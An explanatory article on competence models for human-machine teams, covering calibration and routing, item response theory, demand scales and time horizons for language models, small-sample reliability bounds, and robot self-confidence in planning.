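# Competence models for human-machine teams in high-stakes operations

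## What a competence model is and what it is for

A competence model estimates the probability that a particular team member, human or machine, will do a particular task correctly under particular conditions. A team that mixes people and machines has to decide, many times a day, who should take the next case. A screening clinic can give a mammogram to a radiologist or to a classifier, and the operator of a search robot can let it cross a field of rubble alone or steer it. Each choice is an act of delegation, which means giving a team member a task along with the authority to carry it out. Delegation goes better when whoever decides has a good idea of how each member would do on the case.

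In symbols, the quantity is P(correct | m, x, c, t), where m is the member, x the task, c the conditions and t the time. The member is one radiologist or one version of a program, not humans or AI in general. Conditions include fog, poor image quality and time pressure. Time matters because people tire and learn, and vendors replace software. Similar expressions appear in recent work on AI evaluation. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes an "assessor", a model trained on test results, as a distribution R(r | π, μ) over the results r that a system with profile π will get on task instance μ. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such assessors, narrows the output to the probability that a language model's answer to a single question is valid. Both papers concern machines, but the same kind of expression applies equally well to people.

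Defining "correctly" requires a decision about how to treat different kinds of error. A reader of mammograms can miss a tumour or recall a healthy woman, and these mistakes have different consequences. A competence model can include a separate probability for each kind of error, while the delegation rule determines how much weight each one gets.

Average accuracy is the most common substitute for a competence model, and a poor one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on foreseeing where AI systems will succeed and fail, shows why with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have an expected performance of 62.5%, but they fail in different combinations of fog and winding roads. A simple curve based on how winding the road is predicts the first system's performance well, and one based on fog does the same for the second. Two more systems need both variables, and the last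 two follow a complicated pattern, if one exists at all. A passenger setting out on a straight road in fog could use the curves to choose a car, but not the average, which is the same for all six. The paper also argues that predictability deserves priority over performance. That seems right where another team member can take the cases the first would fail, or where leaving a case undone does little harm. Where neither holds, foreseeing a failure does little good, and the team should choose the system with the better average.

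A competence model also differs from stated confidence, which is what a member reports about its own answer, such as a language model's 95% confidence in a diagnosis. Stated confidence may be a useful input to a competence model, but members can be confident and wrong. It also tends to come after the work is done, whereas an outside model can make its prediction before the member starts.

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a team member, and it can be too high or too low for the member's competence. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military teams, treats trust as depending on performance relative to expectations. People trust an analogue watch, which does very little, because it does the one thing they expect of it. The report proposes measuring an AI system's "over-promise rate", the fraction of relevant situations in which the system falls short of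 what people expected. A system's rate can therefore improve with no gain in competence if its makers promise less. Trust can also exceed what the evidence supports, as in automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

An institution decides a machine's level of autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a person must approve, watch or take over, and competence does not settle that decision either. The National Academies committee reports general agreement in its field that a human should be in charge of the team, for ethical as well as practical reasons, and it rejects the idea that teammates must have equal abilities or equal authority. A hospital may leave a decision with a doctor even when a classifier outperforms that doctor. A competence model would show the hospital how many additional errors to expect from that choice.

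### Calibration and discrimination

The quality of a competence model depends on its calibration and its discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives a team member an 80% chance of being right, the member is right 80% of the time. A model discriminates well if it can separate the cases a member will get right from those the member will get wrong. A model can have either property without the other.

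Suppose a team member reads 100 images, half of them clear and half blurred. It gets 80 right, including 49 of the clear images and 31 of the blurred ones. Three people estimate the member's chance of success on each image.

| Estimate | Clear images | Blurred images | Calibrated | Right case ranked above wrong one | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 80% | yes | 50% | 0.160 |
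| By image quality | 98% | 62% | yes | 78% | 0.128 |
| Timid | 60% | 50% | no | 78% | 0.207 |

The fifth column measures discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen image that the member read correctly has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen image that it misread, counting a tie as half. The flat estimate scores 0.5, no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. The flat estimate has a better Brier score than the timid one, although only the timid one carries any information about which images the member is likely to misread.

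The timid estimate is easy to repair. Anyone with a record of outcomes can replace 60% with 98% and 50% with 62%, which produces the estimate by image quality. Relabelling can't repair the flat estimate, because every image has the same number and would still have the same number afterwards. Poor calibration can often be corrected with a record of outcomes, but correcting poor discrimination requires information that the estimate lacks.

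### Choosing between two members

Suppose two team members, A and B, are each right on 90% of cases. Half the cases are type 1, on which A scores 98% and B scores 82%, and the other half are type 2, on which the scores are reversed. An estimate that puts both members at 90% on every case is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A router, the rule or model that decides which member takes each case, can do no better with this estimate than choosing at random, so the team will be right 90% of the time.

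A router that always recognises the type sends type 1 to A and type 2 to B, and the team scores 98%. If the router recognises the type only 80% of the time, the team scores 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 82 = 94.8%. In general, the team scores 82 + 16q per cent, where q is the share of cases whose type the router gets right. At q = 0.5 the team does as well as either member alone. When q is higher, the team outperforms its best member, which is called complementarity. When q is lower, the team scores lower than either member would alone. The members' average competence (90%) and their competence on a given case (98% or 82%) stay fixed throughout, and only the router's accuracy changes.

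The team could exceed 98% accuracy with a router that predicted individual errors. If the two members err independently within each type of case, both are wrong on only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, of cases, so such a router would raise the team's accuracy above 99%. Real members often err on the same cases, which leaves less to gain.

That possibility also shows why discrimination for each member separately is not enough for routing. Suppose A and B both score 98% on clear images and 62% on blurred ones. A competence model that predicts these scores discriminates well for each of them, but it cannot improve routing, because A and B are equally accurate on each kind of image. The model can still be used to mark blurred images for a second reading or a repeat scan.

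Calibration matters again when the two members' estimates come from different sources. Suppose that, in the first example, A's estimate is 99% on every case and B's is never above 95%. A router that picks the higher estimate will send every case to A, including the type 2 cases on which B is far better.

Calibration guarantees still less when the decision is made by a person who has their own view of the case. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) studies a classifier that gives a person its probability that the answer to a question is yes, while the person may know things that the classifier does not. The paper proves that in infinitely many such problems, the classifier's confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet a rational person may be unable to find the best policy from it. As an invented example, suppose the person leans towards yes half the time, whatever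 the classifier's figure. Among cases the classifier puts at 40%, the answer is yes in 80% of those where the person leans towards yes and in none of the rest. Among cases it puts at 60%, the answer is yes in 40% of those where the person leans towards yes and in 80% of the rest. Both figures are exactly right on average, but when the person leans towards yes, the higher figure marks the cases where yes is less likely. No rule of the form "act when both of us are confident" will therefore find the best decisions.

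The same weakness shows up outside constructed examples. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online questions from nine sources, ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. They left out one source on which the model was almost always right. On the test questions from the other eight, the model scored 68.9% and the majority vote of the people scored 49.9%. The researchers then adjusted both sets of confidence ratings to match observed frequencies and used them to choose between the model's answer and the people's. The combination scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

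Better routing could have improved the result further. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router could have gained about nine points. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the model's confidence, which was distributed in much the same way across its right and wrong answers. Recalibration could not fix this, for the same reason it cannot fix the flat estimate described above. The size of the possible gain is specific to this pairing, because the participants were not specialists and a stronger human team would have been right on more of the questions the model got wrong.

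### From fixed lists to estimates by case

In 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the American authorities on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), compared people with machines to help decide which should do what. Engineers later called this comparison the Fitts list. It includes six things people do better: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It also includes five that "present-day machines" do better: responding quickly and powerfully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

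As a delegation rule, the list would assign each function to the kind of agent that is better at it. Fitts and colleagues were more careful, warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Their report's first research objective was to measure how well people perform particular tasks, how much individuals vary, and how a person compares with a particular machine. This objective is close to a request for competence models. In 1962, Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list.

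Later researchers turned from the division of functions to degrees of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-step scale that runs from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the idea separately to acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system can be highly automated at the first stage and hardly at all at the last. These scales describe how much authority a machine has, but a designer choosing a level also needs to know how likely the machine is to be right, which the scales do not measure.

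Estimates for each case replaced fixed lists by type of agent for three reasons. First, the lists go out of date. Machines now do inductive reasoning and pattern recognition, which the 1951 list reserved for people. Second, "human" and "machine" are wide categories, and two radiologists may differ more from each other than the better one does from a classifier. Third, and most seriously, a list that names one agent as better at reading images sends every image to that agent, so the team in the two-member example stays at 90% whether the list names A or B. Lists are still useful at the design stage, when engineers have to decide what to build and have no cases yet. They are also the right choice when one member is better on every kind of case, because a router then can't improve on always using that member.

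The American defence research agency DARPA made case-by-case estimates of competence an explicit goal in January 2019, when it launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, CAML. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) described a four-year plan, with three years of research and one of demonstrations. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, machine-learning systems of the time could perform well in familiar settings but could not report how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. The agency wanted such reports so that operators could choose among machines for a mission and decide how much autonomy to grant them. The programme has since ended.

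In DARPA's launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports that it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99% accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts. If the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 94% to almost 100%. The first car's interval, at 900 successes in 1,000, runs from about 88% to 92%. On sampling error alone, the rider should take the second car despite its shorter record. But the counts don't show whether those 99 attempts were as hard as tonight's drive. If they all took place on well-lit streets in light drizzle, the 99% measures accuracy on an easier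 task.

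## Estimating ability from past performance

A team member's success rate depends on the difficulty of their tasks as well as their ability. A surgeon who takes the hardest operations may have a worse record than a less skilled colleague who takes routine ones. The second car in DARPA's example may have a better record than its ability warrants because its tasks were easier. To predict the next result from earlier ones, a competence model has to separate the team member's ability from the demands of the task.

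### Ability and demand on one scale

Psychologists developed item response theory to make this separation in educational tests. The theory puts people and questions on the same scale. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the member's ability, b is the demand of the task, e is the constant 2.718, and the slope a sets how sharply the probability of success falls as demand rises past ability. When ability and demand are equal, this probability is 50%.

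Suppose a member has an ability of 1 and the slope is 1.5. On a task with a demand of 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%. On a task with a demand of 2, it gives 1 / (1 + e^(1.5)), or 18%. With a slope of 3, it gives 95% and 5% for the same two tasks. A steep slope makes a member easy to predict, since most tasks are then either well within its ability or well beyond it.

To estimate these quantities, analysts tabulate who got which question right and search for the abilities, demands and slopes that make the table most probable. They can then compare two people who answered different questions, if enough other people answered both sets. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so adding 10 to every ability and every demand would not change the result. Analysts usually set zero at the average ability of the group they tested.

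That convention causes problems with machines. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) object that the estimates depend on which systems and questions were analysed, and AI systems replace one another quickly. Their other objection, which matters more for delegation, is that the theory estimates a question's difficulty from the answers people gave to it, so a question nobody has answered has no value of b. A variant called the linear logistic test model estimates difficulty from features of the question, but the standard methods can't make predictions for new questions, such as each new mammogram in a screening clinic.

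### A robot that learns what its partner can do

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, avoid the problem by assuming that each task's demands are stated in advance. In their method, a robot decides whether it or a person should do the next task. They call the robot's estimate of the probability of success "artificial trust".

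Each team member has a list of capabilities, such as classifying objects and handling them, and each capability is a number between 0 and 1. A task has a matching list of requirements. The robot has exact values for its own capabilities but only a range for each of the person's, initially from 0 to 1. If a requirement is below the range, the robot sets the chance of success to 1, and if it is above the range, the robot sets it to 0. Within the range, the chance falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the requirement increases.

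For example, suppose the robot estimates that a person's classifying ability lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and their handling ability between 0.5 and 0.9. Sorting an item requires 0.5 for classifying and 0.6 for handling. The chance of success is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 75% for classifying and (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 75% for handling. The robot multiplies the two to get 56%, so great strength at handling cannot make up for weakness at classifying. Multiplication also assumes that the capabilities are independent, so Ali and colleagues advise merging any that are closely related.

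After the person attempts a task, the robot calculates their success rate on that task so far. It then searches for the capability ranges whose predictions best match the observed rates. A success tends to raise the bottom of a range, and a failure tends to lower the top. A failure does not show which capability fell short, so the robot may need results from other tasks to identify it.

The robot gives each task to the member with the higher expected reward, which is

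p × r_s + (1 − p) × r_f − c

where p is the chance of success, r_s the reward for success, r_f the penalty for failure (a negative number) and c the cost of using that member. Ali and colleagues warn against leaving out the penalty where people could be hurt, but their simulations do leave it out. They also set the robot's cost at a quarter of the reward for success and the person's at two thirds. With those numbers, the person gets a task only if their chance of success is more than 42 percentage points above the robot's (2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12). If a failure cost nine times what a success earned, the required margin would be about 4 points. The competence model would be the same in both cases, and many tasks would change hands.

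All of the results come from simulations. Each of ten runs had 500 tasks, one simulated person with capabilities of 0.55 and 0.75, and one simulated robot with 0.7 and 0.4. When the robot already knew the person's capabilities, the team succeeded on 80% of tasks in the median run, compared with 66% under random allocation. An existing rule, which picks the cheaper of the members able to do a task, reached 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the robot had to learn the capabilities from nothing, the team reached 77%, slightly below the 79% that the existing rule reached even with both of the person's capabilities overestimated by 0.1.

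The new method did earn more reward, with 47% of the possible total when capabilities were known and 41% while learning them, compared with 38% for the existing rule in both cases. Part of this lead comes from how the simulation scored discarded tasks. The existing rule discards tasks that neither member can do, but the simulation counted each one as a failure by the person or the robot, chosen at random, and deducted that member's cost. A real team that turned down an impossible task might incur no cost.

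When both members' capabilities were known, the simulated person succeeded on 96% of their tasks and the robot on 74% of its own. Most of the gap comes from the allocation rule, which assigned tasks that exceeded both members' capabilities to the robot because it was cheaper. Judging the two by these success rates would therefore underrate the robot.

The robot learned quickly. Its error about each capability, measured as the summed distance of both ends of its estimated range from the true value, started at 1 and fell to about 0.25 after the person had done ten tasks and about 0.14 after twenty. But the simulation made learning easy, because outcomes followed a steep logistic curve of the kind used in item response theory, with a slope of 50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only one capability is in doubt, the person succeeds 99.3% of the time at a task 0.1 below their ability and 0.7% of the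 time at a task 0.1 above it. Real people are much less consistent, so a robot would need more observations to locate their limits.

Inconsistency also exposes a weakness that Ali and colleagues describe. If the person happens to fail an easy task early on, the range may narrow to a value that is too low. The robot then stops giving the person such tasks, so it never observes the successes that would correct the error.

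### Inferring capabilities from behaviour

A robot often has no clear success or failure to learn from. A new partner who leaves a bulky object for the robot to carry may be unable to lift it or may prefer another job. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) try to infer a partner's abilities from how a whole joint task unfolded, and to reuse the estimate on different tasks with the same partner.

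The method treats each of the partner's capabilities as either present or absent. After a task, the program samples 500 possible sets of capabilities. For each set, it plans how the pair would have done the task and compares the plan with what happened. It keeps the sets whose plans are close enough, and estimates that the partner has any capability that appears in more than half of them. The next joint plan uses this estimate.

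In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates had almost no errors after five tasks. The simulated partner at first overruled the robot on about 75% of actions. That share dropped below 30% with a highly capable partner and below 5% with a partner who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom.

Results were more mixed in a simulated version of the cooking game Overcooked. After five tasks, the program misjudged about a fifth of the partner's ten capabilities, and it assigned the partner far fewer impossible actions than a robot that assumed a fully capable partner. But for two of the three types of partner, the share of overruled actions barely changed. There are many good ways to make a salad, so knowing that a partner can chop is not enough to predict whether the partner will chop next.

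Capabilities were harder to estimate from human play. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing 15 rounds each, with restrictions on what each player could do, and ran the method on the recordings. Depending on the restrictions, it got 46% to 75% of the capabilities wrong, while random guessing would get about half wrong. People rarely followed the single plan the program predicted, so it rejected nearly every set of capabilities, including correct ones. A second version compared each recording with up to 50 plans per set and lowered the error rate to between 27% and 39%. The researchers have not yet tested whether people work better with a robot that uses these estimates.

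A yes-or-no capability also cannot represent someone who succeeds 70% of the time. When every team member can do the task and the question is how reliably they do it, a graded scale of ability is the better starting point.

### Demand scales for language models

Ali and colleagues assumed that the demands of every task are already specified. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of questions put to language models, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without their knowledge might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

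Each scale has a written rubric with three example questions for every level. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, the researchers had five people rate a sample and settle on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. These demand levels do not depend on which systems have answered a question, so even a question that no system has tried can be rated.

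In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate at each level of demand. At level 3 of natural-science knowledge, for instance, they include only questions that demand no more than 3 on every other scale, so that a failure caused by hard algebra isn't mistaken for a lack of chemistry knowledge. They fit a logistic curve to the points and define the ability as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on this scale and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would push that average below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

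Comparing a model's profile of 18 abilities with the demands of a test can explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek's small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K but only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K typically demand levels 0 to 2 on these scales, while those in OlymMATH Hard demand around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scores 59.1% on GPQA, a science test with moderate reasoning demands that also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

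A router could also use differences between profiles. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step gain in logic, mathematics and social understanding. A team with a large ordinary model and a small reasoning model would have reason to send them different questions.

To predict success on single questions, the researchers trained a separate assessor for each of 15 language models. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared these assessors with two "black-box" assessors that work from the question's text. One was a random forest that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of the words. The other was a language model with 8 billion parameters,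 trained further to predict success. In the table, the first figure in each cell measures discrimination (0.5 is chance), and the second is the average calibration error (lower is better).

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
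| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels were better calibrated than the trained language model but discriminated no better between successes and failures. Training on them took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, excluding the work of rating the questions, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. The demand levels did discriminate better when whole tasks or benchmarks were missing from the training data. Black-box assessors can learn that a model does well on questions worded in a certain way, but such clues stop working when the questions come from a different source.

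These averages hide a difference between models. For GPT-4o, discrimination fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a shortage of very hard questions, which left few failures to learn from. The shortage will be worse for the stronger models released since then, until someone adds harder questions and extends the scales. The scales also cover only text, so they can't yet rate the demands of a mammogram or a field of rubble.

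### The time horizon as a single scale

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's demand only by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, with known or estimated human completion times, and fits a logistic curve to each agent's success against the logarithm of that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. In item response theory terms, the horizon is the agent's ability and the task's length is the task's demand.

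On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The curve through these two points gives a success rate of about 63% for a task that takes a person two hours, 88% for one that takes ten minutes, and 99% for one that takes about 7 seconds. The 7-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, since it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliable performance.

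The right point on the curve depends on how serious a failure would be. When an automatic test catches every mistake and the task is easy to retry, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, provided its attempts are independent. A hospital that can't detect a wrong dose until the patient reacts needs reliability far above 80%.

Measured horizons also depend on the tasks and method used. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the same model's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes on a revised set of tasks. In March, a correction to the method lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's existing tasks. The best models had reached that range by then, so the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons is hard to measure precisely.

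A single scale of task length is easy to understand, but it combines different reasons for failure. Zhou and colleagues include a similar measure, based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, as only one of their 18 scales. They give the example of ten simple additions, which are harder to get all right than one but require no more mathematical skill. A team member that gets each addition right 98% of the time, independently, will get all ten right 82% of the time. A supervisor could correct these errors by checking each sum, but checking would help less with a ten-minute task that required knowledge the member lacked.

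### When the record is short

A language model can be tested on 16,000 questions, but a surgeon or a search robot can't be tested that many times. Most team members have short performance records, so a competence model should treat estimates of their ability as very uncertain.

The Beta distribution is a simple way to do this. Suppose an analyst considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible before seeing any results. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) posterior distribution over the member's true success rate, with mean (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). The table compares two members who have each succeeded 95% of the time.

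| Record | Posterior | Mean | Central 95% range | Chance that the true rate is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | Beta(20, 2) | 90.9% | 76% to 99% | 36% |
| 190 of 200 | Beta(191, 11) | 94.6% | 91% to 97% | 0.8% |

If a task requires a success rate of at least 90%, the longer record is good evidence that the member qualifies. The shorter record shows the same percentage but leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the member does not qualify.

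With only 20 cases, the starting assumption noticeably affects the estimate. An analyst who knows that comparable colleagues succeed about 90% of the time might give that knowledge the weight of 20 cases and start from Beta(18, 2). A record of 19 successes in 20 then gives Beta(37, 3), with a mean of 92.5%. Using colleagues' success rates helps with new members, and Ali and colleagues likewise suggest a better initial estimate for large teams with few tasks. However, it can also make an unusually poor member look average for longer.

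Dividing a record by conditions makes the shortage worse. A member with 200 cases spread evenly over ten conditions has only 20 in each, so a separate estimate for each would be as uncertain as the first row of the table. Fitting one logistic curve to all 200 cases reduces this uncertainty, because results at one level of demand also help to estimate ability at the next. The gain depends on the demand scale being right. If fog affects a robot in a way that the scale doesn't capture, the curve will not show the difference.

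### What a clean record proves

High-stakes tasks often require failure rates so low that a team member may never fail during testing. This does not show that the member's failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

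A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, a team member needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 300 days at 100 cases a day. If it fails once along the way, it needs about 47,000 trials instead. If the vendor replaces the software halfway through, the earlier trials tested a different member, and counting them requires a further argument.

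The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a test's 30,000 images come from 300 patients, with 100 images each. If the classifier's mistakes depend mainly on the patient's anatomy, the test is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and the upper limit it supports for the error rate is closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

Even a large number of independent trials can mislead if they do not resemble operations. Suppose a robot completes 30,000 trials without a failure, but only 30 of them take place in fog. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate in fog. If a tenth of real missions are in fog, the overall failure rate could be close to 1%, which is 100 times the 0.01% limit calculated from all 30,000 trials. If none of the trials took place in fog, the test would put no limit on the failure rate there.

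When the conditions are known and the trials cover each of them, an analyst can correct for a different mix of conditions. The member in the earlier example, who read 98% of clear images and 62% of blurred ones correctly, scored 80% on a test with equal numbers of each. In a clinic where 90% of images are clear, the expected score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 62 = 94.4%. The analyst cannot correct for a condition that nobody recorded. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the supplement to *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that benchmarks for language models have the same weakness, because real problems in a field may be harder or easier than those in the test. Rating a sample of the real problems on the demand scales would at least show how far they differ from the test problems. For problems outside the range of the trials, the estimate depends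 on the shape of the curve, and it is safer to run more trials there before delegating any.

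## Robots that estimate whether their plan will succeed

A robot sent to a new disaster site has no record of success there, but if it has a model of the site, it can simulate its plan many times and count how often the plan works. This gives the person delegating the task an estimate of the plan's chance of success before the robot moves. The estimate can be wrong if the model is wrong, the planner did a poor job, or the robot is pursuing the wrong goal.

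### Planning when actions have uncertain results

Most methods in this field start from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task whose actions have uncertain results. It lists the possible states of the world and the actions available in each. For every action, it gives the probability of reaching each next state and a reward, a number for how good or bad the step is. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

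A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The state is the positions of the truck and the gang on a road network. At each step the truck can go straight, turn, go back or wait. In one version it earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step on which neither happens.

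On a small network, a planner can find the best policy by working through every state. Large networks have too many states for that, so the truck uses Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates possible sequences of moves from the current position, up to a limited depth, and picks the most promising first move. The resulting policy may be good but not the best.

### Five factors

Israelsen and colleagues' framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, has five scores because a plan can fail for different reasons that need different remedies.

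| Factor | What the robot would compute | Failure it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How far the plan's simulated results rise above or fall below the operator's threshold | The task is too hard |
| Solver quality | How the plan's simulated rewards compare with those of a more thorough planner | The planner searched too little |
| Model quality | How well the model's predictions fit what the robot observes | The world does not behave as the model predicts |
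| Alignment quality | How well the states and rewards represent what the operator wants | The robot is pursuing the wrong goal |
| Past experience | How this robot and similar ones did on related tasks | A problem that the designers left out of the model |

Only the first two have a worked-out method for computing them. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) explains that researchers had studied those two on the assumption that the other three were ideal. It also mentions an experiment in which 255 people used the two scores to decide whether to dispatch the truck.

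### Outcome assessment

To compute the outcome score, the robot simulates its plan many times and records the total reward from each run. The operator sets a threshold, the lowest acceptable total. In the doughnut example, a threshold of 0 means the truck must reach its destination within ten steps, since the step penalties would otherwise cancel the reward for arriving.

The robot then calculates two averages over all the runs. The average gain, G, is the amount by which the reward exceeds the threshold, counting runs below the threshold as zero. The average shortfall, L, is the amount by which the reward falls below the threshold, counting runs above it as zero. With the formula's steepness setting at 1, the score is

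I_O = (G − L) / (G + L)

It runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run clears the threshold.

In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, half the runs end with a reward of 25 and half with −5. With a threshold of 0, G is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and L is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the score is 10 / 15, or about 0.67. If the operator raises the threshold to 10, the gains and shortfalls are both 15 points and the score drops to 0. At a threshold of 20, it is −0.67. The plan is the same in all three cases, so the operator can't interpret the score without knowing the threshold.

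A score of 0.67 is also a poor guide to how often the plan will succeed. In the example, the plan clears a threshold of 0 in only half the runs. A plan that earned 10 points in 90% of runs and lost 18 in the rest would have G = 9 and L = 1.8, which also gives 0.67. An operator who must not lose the truck would want to tell these two plans apart. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Another limitation is that a plan that always clears the threshold scores 1, whether it does so by one point or by a thousand.

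The framework also allows a version of the score that counts successes and failures but ignores their size. If P is the share of runs that clear the threshold, this score is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1. The first plan now scores 0 and the second 0.8, and anyone can convert the score back into a probability of success. This version is a competence model in the strict sense. The version based on size is also useful, because a delivery that arrives a minute late is a smaller failure than a stolen truck. An operator deciding whether to delegate would benefit from seeing both.

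Israelsen and colleagues calculated the size-based score on three road networks, with 1,000 simulated deliveries on each. In the first, the truck could not reach its destination without being captured, and the score was −1. The second had few routes, so success depended on luck in how the gang moved, and the score was low. The third had several escape routes and a positive score. The truck used the best possible policy on each network, so the differences in score came from the road layout, not the planner.

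### Solver quality

A low outcome score is harder to interpret when the policy may not be the best one. On the third network, which had several escape routes, Israelsen and colleagues also simulated a policy from a planner that had not finished converging. Every run fell below the threshold and the score was −1, the same as on the network where success was impossible. A dispatcher who saw only that score might cancel a delivery when the planner just needed more computing time.

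The solver quality score should prevent this mistake. It compares the robot's planner with a trusted planner, which is slower and more thorough. Each planner produces a range of simulated rewards. The score depends on how much the two ranges overlap, which planner has the higher average, and how large the difference is relative to the usual rewards for such tasks. It runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two planners do equally well and a lower score means the robot's planner does worse.

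The score depends heavily on how much rewards usually vary on similar tasks. In one invented example, the robot's planner had a lower average reward than the trusted planner. It scored 0.67 when rewards varied by 5 points overall, but 0.002 when they varied by only 0.05, because the same gap between the planners was very large relative to that smaller range.

A robot relies on a weaker planner in the field because it cannot run the trusted one there, so Israelsen and colleagues ran the trusted planner in advance on 341 randomly generated road networks. They used the results to train two neural networks that take features of a new task and predict the average and spread of the trusted planner's rewards. The robot can compare its own simulated rewards with these predictions.

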